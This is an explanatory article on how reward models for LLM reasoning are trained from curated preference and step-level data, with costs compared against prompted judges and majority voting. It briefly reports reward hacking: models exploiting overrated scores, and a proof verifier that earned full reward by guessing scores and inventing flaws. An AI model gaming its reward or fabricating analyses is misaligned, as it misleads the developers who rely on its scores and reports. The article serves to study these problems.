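# Trained reward models for reasoning: how they are built from curated preference data, and what they cost compared with training-free judges

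## What is a reward model for reasoning, and what counts as training-free?

A reward model is a model trained to score an answer or a reasoning step. The answers usually come from a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the score estimates how good or correct the text is. To build a reward model, a developer collects labelled examples, cleans them and runs a training job. Training-free scorers don't require these steps. The usual ones are a general language model prompted to assess the answer (a prompted judge), a vote among many sampled answers, and the probabilities a model assigned to its own tokens as it generated them.

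Developers began using reward models in language-model training around 2022 to bring chatbots' answers closer to what people preferred. Reasoning is a stricter test because a solution to a maths problem can be clear and polite but still wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe reward models for reasoning as putting more weight on whether the steps leading to the answer are correct, and on which of those steps made the answer right or wrong.

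The simplest use of a score is to choose among several solutions to the same question. When a language model picks tokens with some randomness, repeated attempts produce different solutions, some right and some wrong. Best-of-N means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. A score can also guide a search before a solution is complete. The system scores several possible next steps, extends the better ones and drops the rest. In reinforcement learning, a scorer can supply a number for each of the model's attempts at a problem, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with high numbers more likely. Scoring errors do more damage here than in choosing, because training pushes the model towards whatever the scorer overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking.

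### One wrong step, four scorers

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give a real example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Tim cancels his $60 cable package and takes up streaming. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. How much does he save? A language model's solution, split into steps, ran like this:

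1. Tim pays $60 for cable.
2. Netflix costs $10.
3. The Hulu and Disney Plus bundle costs $10 × 80% = $8.
4. He pays $10 + $8 = $18 for streaming.
5. He saves $60 − $18 = $42.

Step 3 is wrong because it doesn't account for the word "each". The bundle costs $20 × 80% = $16, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34. Steps 4 and 5 build on this mistake but add no new ones.

An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. The one Zhang and colleagues trained gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The text looks like a correct solution, and a single score doesn't show which step the model misjudged.

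A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. A good one might give these five steps 0.99, 0.98, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.70 (invented numbers). Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is correct according to the PRM. Here the product is about 0.02, and the low third score shows where the error is.

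A prompted judge receives the problem, the solution and an instruction. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told general models to check a solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the first one with an error. A capable judge would write that two services at $10 each come to $20 before the discount, and return step 3. A weaker one might find nothing wrong. Other prompts require less output. The "Vanilla" judge that Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested in *JudgeBench* only names the better of two answers, with no explanation.

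Majority voting samples many solutions to a question and returns the most common final answer, without checking the steps. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with 40 samples per question. If 25 of the 40 end in $34 and nine in $42, the vote returns $34 and the faulty solution is discarded. This relies on correct reasoning converging on one answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. On GSM8K, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% without any labels or extra training. But if the model misreads the word "each" in most attempts, the vote returns $42, and taking more samples only makes that outcome more certain. The method also needs final answers that a program can match against each other, so it doesn't work for essays.

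Lightman and colleagues compared three of these methods on recent American exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, with 100 sampled solutions per question. Best-of-N with their PRM got 72.9% right, best-of-N with their outcome reward model 63.8%, and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome model therefore gained only 2.5 percentage points over majority voting, which needs no trained reward model. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the gap between them is not purely the effect of scoring steps.

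### How a reward model learns its scores

When the labels are preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one), the standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

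The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

Loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Say the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82. The loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, if the labeller chose A, and −ln 0.18, or 1.70, if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training changes the weights more, to reduce the difference between the scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the canonical way to train a reward model. The Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which ranks first in the paper's table, also learned from preference pairs.

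The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero, and a 2.0 on one problem need not mean the same as a 2.0 on another. The score ranks answers to the same prompt and is not the probability that an answer is correct.

PRMs usually learn from right-or-wrong labels on the steps. Write y_i for the label of step i (1 if correct, 0 if not) and r_i for the model's score between 0 and 1. The loss is a sum of cross-entropy terms, one per step:

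Loss = −Σ [ y_i ln r_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − r_i) ]

Lightman and colleagues label steps only up to the first wrong one, so Tim's solution would contribute the three labels 1, 1 and 0. With the invented scores above, the loss terms are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, which sum to 0.08. If the model had given step 3 a score of 0.90, the term for that step would have been 2.30. Stopping at the first error avoids having to decide how to label steps 4 and 5, which are valid deductions from a false premise. An outcome reward model with right-or-wrong labels uses the same formula with one term for the whole solution.

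The formula assumes the labels are given, but obtaining them is the hard part. Lightman and colleagues built the PRM800K dataset by paying people to label steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still names getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for PRMs.

In reinforcement learning, outcome and process scores differ in when the reward arrives. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) define an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, while a process reward is given at the end of each step. With only an outcome reward, the training algorithm has to determine which of several thousand tokens contributed to it.

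### Trained or untrained, written or unwritten

Models that judge reasoning can differ in whether they were trained for scoring and in whether they write an analysis before their verdict. All four combinations exist, but people often conflate the two differences by using "reward model" to mean a trained network that outputs a number and "LLM judge" to mean an off-the-shelf model that writes a review.

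| | Gives only a score or verdict | Writes an analysis first |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for scoring | The PRM of Lightman and colleagues | The generative verifier of Zhang and colleagues |
| Not trained for scoring | The "Vanilla" judge in the tests of Tan and colleagues | The general models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to find errors |

The generative verifier combines the two. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to write out a check of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled checks. On Tim's cable bill, the written check found the error in step 3, and the score was 0.0015. They also trained a version to answer "Yes" or "No" without writing a check first. That version belongs in the top left cell, even though it is also called "generative".

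Anyone comparing costs has to check whether a model was trained to judge, because the names "judge" and "reward model" don't reliably show this. Tan and colleagues test several "judges", including PandaLM and JudgeLM, which were fine-tuned on preference data. Liu and colleagues class the prompted judge as a generative reward model, although it needs no training for the task.

A written analysis can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the training reward depended only on the format and on how close the score was to an expert's, so a verifier could get the full reward on a flawed proof by guessing the right score and inventing the flaws. They then trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws were real and included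 its assessment in the reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second model also graded the analyses for this comparison, so the size of the gain is a little uncertain.

### Who pays for "training-free"

"Training-free" describes only the user's costs. The general model behind a prompted judge was very expensive to train, and much of its skill as a judge comes from that training. Liu and colleagues find a close relationship between how well a model reasons and how well it judges when prompted. The model's maker paid for the training, and all of the model's users share that cost through the price. Trained reward models also benefit from such training, since their builders normally start from an existing language model (Lightman and colleagues started from GPT-4). A comparison can therefore leave out the shared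 cost and count what each scorer adds.

Two quantities cover most of it. The fixed cost is what someone spends on data, labels and training before a scorer gives its first verdict. The cost per verdict is what they spend each time it assesses one solution. For n verdicts,

total cost = fixed cost + n × cost per verdict

A prompted judge has a fixed cost close to zero, though somebody still has to write the prompt and ideally test it on labelled examples. Training a judge mostly raises the fixed cost. Having it write an analysis mostly raises the cost per verdict, because the model has to generate every token of the analysis. A trained generative verifier is both trained and writes an analysis, so both costs are higher.

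How much this matters depends on n, which varies widely. Picking the best of 16 answers takes 16 verdicts. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 sampled outputs per step, so about 5.3 million outputs each needed a reward.

The fixed cost can also recur, because developers may have to retrain the reward model. As reinforcement learning changes a model, its outputs drift away from the text on which the reward model was trained, and Pan and colleagues point out that the reward model must then extrapolate. The fixed cost can also include verdicts from a prompted language model. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek kept 66,000 preference pairs, each labelled by averaging four such verdicts, so at least 264,000 verdicts went into the training set.

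### What the main benchmarks measure

Cheap verdicts are worth little if they are wrong, and three benchmarks come up constantly in claims about accuracy. They test different skills.

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or certified that there was none, and a scorer must reach the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues compute the scorer's accuracy separately on the faulty and error-free solutions, and report the harmonic mean as an F1 score. Accuracies of 50% and 90% give an F1 of 64%, below the ordinary average of 70%. A scorer that approves every solution gets an F1 of zero because its accuracy on the faulty ones is zero.

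JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell an objectively right answer from a wrong one. Tan and colleagues built its 350 pairs of answers from hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. They used questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style does little to show which is right. The judge evaluates each pair in both orders. Picking a different answer when the order changes counts as an error, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero.

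RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including maths. In five domains, the scorer must rank the one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing earns 25%. The sixth, "Ties", has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether all the right answers outscore the wrong ones. The overall score is a plain average over the domains, so maths makes up only a sixth of it, which makes it a weak guide to reasoning. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the benchmark track best-of-N results well. They predict reinforcement learning results less reliably, because a high-scoring reward model can do badly if its base model comes from a different family than the model being trained.

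### Where a simple check is enough

Some tasks need neither kind of scorer. A program can check a maths answer against a known numerical result, or run code against test cases. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, rewarding only correct results and proper format, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking and the computation that retraining would take. It used them for general requests in the later R1 model, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer use risked reward hacking.

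This works in training because the developer picks problems with known answers. A user with a new problem has no answer key, and choosing among 16 sampled solutions then takes a vote or a scorer. (Code is a partial exception, if the user has tests.)

An answer key also accepts solutions that are right by luck, which is a problem when the reasoning itself matters. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, the share in which the experts found a faulty step rose steeply with problem difficulty, from 3.5% for GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may well do better.

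Proofs often have no final answer to compare. Unless a proof is written in a formal language that a program can check, a reader has to follow the argument, and Shao and colleagues built their verifier to do this. They used it as the reward for training a proof writer. Human experts confirmed that the trained proof writer solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

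Most everyday requests are even harder to check against an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes the growing use of rubrics to apply reinforcement learning to such tasks. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a model uses to grade each response. Every response needs a grade, but the grader may not need to be very good. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that models trained with inexpensive graders came close to those trained with the best grader tested. Two low-cost options cut estimated grading costs by 98.8% to 99.7% relative to the reference protocols, but very weak graders could harm training.

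## How is preference data collected, curated and turned into a reward model?

Most general-purpose reward models learn from preference pairs, which are pairs of answers with one labeled as better. For reasoning problems, the label can come from a person or a strong language model that compares the two answers, or from a program that checks their final answers against a key. A human label can cost a hundred times as much as a language model's, and labels from each source have different kinds of errors.

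### Three ways to label a pair

Suppose the pair is two solutions to Tim's cable bill, one ending in $34 and the other in $42. A careful person would spot the misread discount, but a hurried one might choose whichever solution looks tidier. Lambert (2025) warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that is still being updated, that human labels often favour long answers, certain formatting and answers that flatter the user. The first lines of an answer can also influence the choice too much. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that their labellers couldn't be experts in every kind of maths and code, and that strong language models were faster and more reliable on these tasks.

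A preference label is also only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer can be wrong, as long as it is better than the other one. If both solutions to Tim's problem were wrong, the labeller would still choose one, and the Bradley-Terry loss would raise its score relative to the other's.

Language models also have biases as labellers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that the order of the two answers affected which one their labelling models preferred, especially with smaller models. They therefore queried the model on each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging the model's preferences across 16 sampled explanations lowered agreement with human labels on summaries from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

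A model that is weak at maths also labels maths poorly. In *HRLAIF* (2024), GPT-3.5 labelled only 55.55% of maths prompts correctly with a basic method, and 80% with a method that split the work into stages. Current models are far better at maths, so these figures are out of date, but label accuracy still depends on the labeller's own ability.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisier but less biased than model labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but more data won't remove a consistent bias. If the labelling model consistently favours confident wording, the reward model will learn to favour it too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, also warns that bias or overconfidence in the labelling model can distort the training objective.

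With an answer key, a program would label the $34 solution as better without checking any steps. This costs almost nothing, but the program also accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck. It can reject good solutions too. If the key lists "34" and the program compares characters, it marks "$34.00" wrong. A wrong answer in the key can reverse every label for that problem.

Answer checking also needs one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then n independent attempts include at least one of each with probability

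1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model solves a problem half the time, four attempts have an 87.5% chance of giving a usable pair, meaning one correct and one incorrect answer. If it solves the problem 95% of the time, the chance is 19%. The method therefore yields few pairs from problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

### What a label costs

Most published prices are for general text, not reasoning. The table also includes an estimate from *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) of what it would cost to label ten public datasets with GPT-4o.

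| Source | Date of prices | Material | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Pairs of summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 (GPT-4) |
| *HRLAIF* | 2024 | General prompts, some in maths | ¥6.3 per pair, with three labellers (about $0.90) | ¥0.32 per prompt with nine answers (GPT-3.5) |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | Mixed public pairs | $0.10–$0.70 | Not disclosed |
| Fan and colleagues | 2026 | Ten public datasets | No estimate | $0.001–$0.004 (GPT-4o) |
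| Lambert | 2026 | Preference data in general | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt | Under $0.01 |

Lee and colleagues calculated the price of human labelling by multiplying an average of 304 words per comparison by Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. Their price for model labelling covers two queries per pair, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. The GPT-4o rates that Fan and colleagues used are a twelfth of the 2023 GPT-4 rates for input and a sixth for output, while human labour hasn't become cheaper in the same way.

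These prices are probably too low for reasoning. Google's rate was for someone to read and classify text, not for a mathematician. Fan and colleagues allowed the judge only 40 tokens of output per pair, enough for a verdict and a brief reason. A 1,000-token check of the maths would raise the price per pair for UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, from 0.4 cents to about 1.3 cents.

By the same estimate, generating both answers for all 849,000 pairs would cost about $3,700, on top of about $1,980 for labelling them.

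Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract with a data vendor for human labels, which costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks. Buyers often have to book maths and coding labellers weeks ahead and should expect to discard part of the early batches. Ideally, the pairs come from the same family of models the developer is about to train, so old pairs become less useful as the models change. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

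### How Skywork got from 40 million pairs to 26 million

Skywork AI avoided much of this expense by starting with preference pairs that others had already published. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from over 40 sources on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. In more than 99% of the pairs, language models had written the prompt, the answers or both. About 40% of the pairs were requests for information, 33% were coding tasks, 7.5% were maths and 2.2% were other reasoning, so the resulting reward models are general-purpose, with some training on maths.

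The first stage covered roughly a million preference pairs over eight rounds, starting from a set of 80,000 that Skywork had released earlier. Language models described each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from an answer, and how to judge that particular case. Human labellers then checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and strong language models, and could have a model run code to check it, but had to make the final decision themselves.

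Liu and colleagues call the human-verified pairs "gold" and used them to test the reward model. They call the pairs labelled by language models "silver" and used them to train it. Each round had three steps:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold pairs.
2. Find the gold pairs that the model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool.
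3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model votes several times, and a final vote combines the models.

The new labels then went into the next round, along with more human ones.

To find similar pairs, the system converts each prompt and its description into a list of numbers (an embedding) and looks for the closest matches. The number of matches it retrieves, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the labelled choice:

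k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the model gave answer A a probability of 0.82. If the human label also favours A, the system retrieves two similar pairs (8 × 0.18 = 1.44, rounded up). If the label favours B, then p, the probability the model gave the human-preferred answer, is 0.18 and the system retrieves eight. It retrieves four for a correct prediction with p just above 0.5. Labelling effort therefore goes mainly to the kinds of pairs the reward model gets wrong.

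The second stage checked the published labels of the other 39 million or so pairs without any new human labeling. Liu and colleagues used the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold reward model" trained only on human-verified pairs. Where the best reward model disagreed with a published label, language models judged the pair again, with gold examples in the prompt as before. A pair stayed in the dataset if the gold reward model agreed with its label and either the best reward model or the language models did too.

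Suppose a public dataset wrongly prefers the $42 solution to Tim's problem. The best reward model gives that label a probability of 0.3, so the language models judge the pair and choose the $34 solution. The system discards the pair because neither the best reward model nor the language models support the published label. If the best reward model had also preferred the $42 solution, the gold reward model could still have rejected the label.

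This process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. For an experimental model, Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them to the training data. When people judged samples of the filter's decisions, they agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of the ones it reversed. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering instead, agreement was 71% and 60%. The second stage needed no new human work, but it relied heavily on the human labels from the first.

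Liu and colleagues built the Skywork reward models from open language models in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A language model normally ends with a layer that gives a probability for each possible next token. A discriminative reward model instead uses the model's last internal state to produce a single score (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026, *GRAM-R²*). Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork models with the Bradley-Terry loss in batches of 10,240 pairs, so one pass over the 26 million pairs took about 2,500 updates.

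### Which parts of the curation helped

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline separately, measuring the reward model's average score across several benchmarks. In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set barely improved the score.

They then compared ways of curating the data in the first round. Curation by language models alone added 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say could be chance. Human curation added 2.3. Putting similar human-labelled pairs in the language models' prompts added 0.9 over plain model labelling. Human guidance also helped in a longer experiment. After eight rounds, the version without it scored 74.2 and the version with it scored 79.0. When both versions also used reversed pairs, the scores were 74.5 and 83.0.

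The people doing the "human curation" had a lot of help. In a separate test, the starting model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Giving them language models' descriptions of each pair raised the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol, with search engines and strong language models, raised it to 3.2. The pairs given to the three groups of labellers could differ by up to 0.6 points before any of this labelling, so the unaided labels may have added nothing. The evidence supports paying people who have good tools, but it is much weaker for human labels alone.

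Agreement with the gold labels shows a similar pattern. On objective questions, language models alone agreed with 75% of the labels and unaided people with 81%. Models combined with human curation agreed with 87%, or 93% when the models also saw similar human-labelled pairs. This comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, because people using language models created the gold labels.

Good curation also reduced the number of pairs needed for training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. But those pairs had already been through the pipeline, so the total effort includes finding and checking them.

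On reasoning questions with objectively right answers, the language models that labelled Skywork's data were better judges than the reward models trained on their labels. The labelling models, voting together, scored 89.6% on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of right and wrong answers to questions in areas such as maths, science and code. The standard 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 83.4% and the experimental one 87.2%. The labelling models also did better on JudgeBench, while the experimental reward model led on the benchmarks of general preferences.

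Lee and colleagues skipped training a reward model and used a language model's ratings directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over summaries from a system that first trained a reward model on labels from a language model of the same size, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lambert thinks most developers don't need to train their own judge unless the task depends on private information. The argument for Skywork's approach is that one small model replaces a group of large ones for each verdict.

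### What Skywork disclosed about its costs

Fewer than 20 trained annotators labeled the pairs over about nine months, with unpaid help from some of the paper's authors. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At the stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in nine months, at a total cost of roughly $8,000 to $82,000. The paper doesn't report the total hours worked, and the times per pair only narrow the total to between about 200 and almost 10,000 hours.

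Skywork trained all its reward models on 64 Nvidia H800 chips but doesn't report how long training took or what the language models' labels cost. Training and these labels are two large parts of the fixed cost, so the low figure for human labelling covers only part of the price of the reward model.

For other developers planning a budget, Liu and colleagues give a formula:

B ≈ c_H × (gold pairs) + c_L1 × (silver pairs) + c_L2 × (second-stage pairs)

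Here B is the total curation cost and each c is a cost per pair. Their example has a budget of $50,000 and assumes $0.50 for a gold pair, $0.05 for a silver pair and $0.01 for a second-stage pair. They suggest spending $25,000 on 50,000 gold pairs and the rest on 500,000 silver pairs and several million second-stage pairs, but the silver pairs alone would use up the remaining $25,000. A split that fits the budget is 50,000 gold pairs ($25,000), 200,000 silver pairs ($10,000) and 1.5 million second-stage pairs ($15,000).

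The result depends heavily on the price of human annotation. At Lambert's $1 to $10 per pair, the same 50,000 gold pairs would cost between $50,000 and $500,000. Reasoning data that needs expert annotators could easily be at the upper end, while the cost of the automated stages would not change.

### Written rationales for generative reward models

A discriminative reward model needs only the label. A generative one that explains its verdict also needs examples of explanations, or rationales, and these take much longer to write than a choice between A and B. If s is the prompt with its two answers, z the rationale and l the label, the training loss for one example is

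Loss = −ln P(z | s) − ln P(l | s, z)

The first term trains the model to write the rationale, and the second trains it to reach the right verdict after writing it.

Wang and colleagues needed human-written rationales for only 40,500 answer pairs, which they took from HelpSteer3, a public Nvidia dataset. They used these to train a separate "preference-proving" model, which receives the prompt, both answers and the correct label, and writes a justification for that label. Justifying a known label is easier than working out the label, so this model needs less data than a reward model.

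The preference-proving model writes several candidate rationales for each pair, and a formula chooses among them:

Score = −ln P(rationale | pair and label) / ln P(rationale)

The score is highest for text that is likely given this pair but unlikely without it. For example, suppose a rationale about the misread discount has a log probability of −40 with Tim's problem as context and −100 without it. Its score is −0.4. A stock phrase about clarity and helpfulness might have log probabilities of −30 and −36, for a score of −0.83, so the system keeps the specific rationale.

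With this method, Wang and colleagues added rationales to one million labelled pairs and trained the first version of GRAM-R² on them. Three rounds of self-training followed, each with another 500,000 unlabelled pairs. GRAM-R² predicted the labels by majority vote over several runs, and the system dropped low-confidence predictions. The preference-proving model then wrote the rationales, and GRAM-R² trained on the enlarged dataset. A final round of training reused the human-written rationales.

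The preference-proving model will also generate a rationale for a wrong label, which is the method's weak point. The filters catch unstable predictions, generic text and badly formatted rationales, but they don't check whether the reasoning is true. A mistake that GRAM-R² makes consistently could therefore end up in the training data with a convincing rationale.

The method still worked well on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model detects small errors despite differences in style. Wang and colleagues trained three models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same labelled pairs. The discriminative one scored 76.0%, an ordinary generative one 79.2% and GRAM-R² 85.7%. On the maths questions, they scored 78.3%, 81.1% and 89.8%. The headline gains of 10.1 and 6.9 points over the other two models come from a version of GRAM-R² that takes a vote over 16 outputs,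 but voting added only 0.4 points to the single-output score.

On RM-Bench, at least, a large supply of curated labels can make up for the lack of rationales. Skywork's discriminative model, built on the same Llama model, scored 92.8% without writing any analysis. It trained on 26 million curated pairs, about ten times as many as GRAM-R² used. GRAM-R² looks more useful to a developer who has few labels for a specific task. After further training on just 1,000 examples from science and engineering, it was 17.1 points more accurate than a generative reward model trained on those examples alone.

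### Preference pairs from raw web text

Fan and colleagues removed the labelling step, so no person or model has to judge the answers. They cut web pages about maths into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk serve as the prompt, and the remaining 1,024 as the preferred answer. The rejected answers are the continuations of the other chunks in the same training batch. A batch of 32 chunks gives each prompt one preferred and 31 rejected answers, which makes 992 comparisons across the batch.

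Training then uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with an added penalty that keeps scores close to zero, because noisy data can otherwise produce extreme scores that mislead best-of-N selection. The experiment used 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 chunks. The labels were free, but training takes more computation than it would with ordinary preference pairs, because the model has to score every prompt in a batch with every continuation. A batch of 32 chunks requires scoring 1,024 texts, compared with 64 for 32 ordinary pairs.

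Training a model to prefer a web page's original continuation over text from elsewhere may not teach it to recognise good reasoning. The original may contain mistakes, and the other text is usually wrong because it doesn't follow from the prompt, not because it contains a faulty step. Telling them apart is a different task from noticing that a discount applies to $20 and not $10. Harder comparisons did produce larger gains. When Fan and colleagues cut the text only at the ends of sentences, the rejected answers tended to come from unrelated passages, and the average gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.8 points. Cutting anywhere kept more neighbouring text together in each batch and raised the average gain to 7.7 points, with a gain of 16.1 points on maths.

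These gains are relative to a model with an untrained scoring layer, which starts close to random guessing. The web-text method's final scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 33.2 to 57.0, depending on the starting model, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1. With 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the web-text method scored 36.2 and Skywork scored 74.7.

The gap was much smaller when the reward models guided reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with their best web-text reward model, and to 41.9% and 43.9% with the two Skywork models they tested. But it also rose to 39.9% with an untrained version of the web-text reward model that had a random scoring layer, so learning from web text accounted for only about 2 of the 15 points gained.

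## What does it cost to label every step of a solution?

Training a process reward model requires a label for every step of a solution, at least up to the first mistake, while a preference pair needs only one label. Whoever labels the steps also has to follow the argument. Developers first paid people to do this. Later they had a model finish each partial solution several times and checked the final answers, or had a strong model read the solution and point out the first error. A single reading by a strong model uses less than a tenth of the tokens that repeated completion does, and has generally produced better labels.

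### Human labels: PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues hired people to label GPT-4's solutions to problems from MATH. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant correct but no progress towards the answer. They could see the right final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. They produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and labels from unfinished tasks, the team had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. (Later papers give other counts for the same dataset.)

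Before the main phase, each labeller had to judge 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. Every later round included 10 to 20 hidden control problems, and the team dropped labellers whose work became too inaccurate.

At first, labellers compared several possible next steps at each point in a solution. They spent much of their time on long, repetitive solutions, and this phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. In the main phase, they read finished solutions and stopped at the first error. The team mostly gave them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each, so labelling these solutions is more informative than labelling obvious blunders.

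Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit of this selection by training smaller models on labels from their large PRM instead of human labellers. Choosing convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. They also tried retraining the selection model as new labels came in, but the process was unstable and the results were no better.

The paper gives no price for the labels. Assuming each label took 30 seconds and a labeller cost $30 an hour, the million or so labels would have taken about 9,000 hours and cost $270,000, or $2.70 per solution. The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

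### Rollouts instead of people: Math-Shepherd

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with an answer key and a second language model, called the completer. They define a good step as one from which it is still possible to reach the right answer. The completer continues the solution N times from each step, and a program checks the final answers of these rollouts. The result can become a label in two ways:

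Hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

Soft label = (rollouts that reach the right answer) / N

Suppose each step of Tim's cable bill problem gets eight rollouts (the counts are invented). After step 2, which is correct, seven rollouts reach the right answer, $34, so the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.875. After step 3, which misreads the discount, seven rollouts end in $42. In the eighth, the completer uses the word "each" in the problem to correct the mistake and reaches $34. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, so the training data will mark the faulty step as correct.

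Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way, using a completer with 7 billion parameters and eight rollouts per step. To check the method, they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with four rollouts were right 86% of the time, compared with 61% to 76% for older automatic methods. The dataset's labels are probably less accurate than that, because they came from the smaller completer and larger completers gave better labels in their tests. Completers also did better on problems they had trained on.

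Accuracy fell when they used more than four rollouts, which they put down to false positives. A little probability shows why. Suppose the completer recovers from a faulty step with probability q and finishes correctly from a sound step with probability p. With N rollouts,

P(faulty step gets a hard label of 1) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

P(sound step gets a hard label of 0) = (1 − p)^N

More rollouts make it less likely that a sound step is rejected but more likely that a faulty one is approved. If q is 10%, the chance of approving the faulty step rises from 34% with four rollouts to 57% with eight. For a sound step in a hard problem, where p might be 20%, the chance of rejecting it falls from 41% to 17%.

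### Rollouts against a single critique

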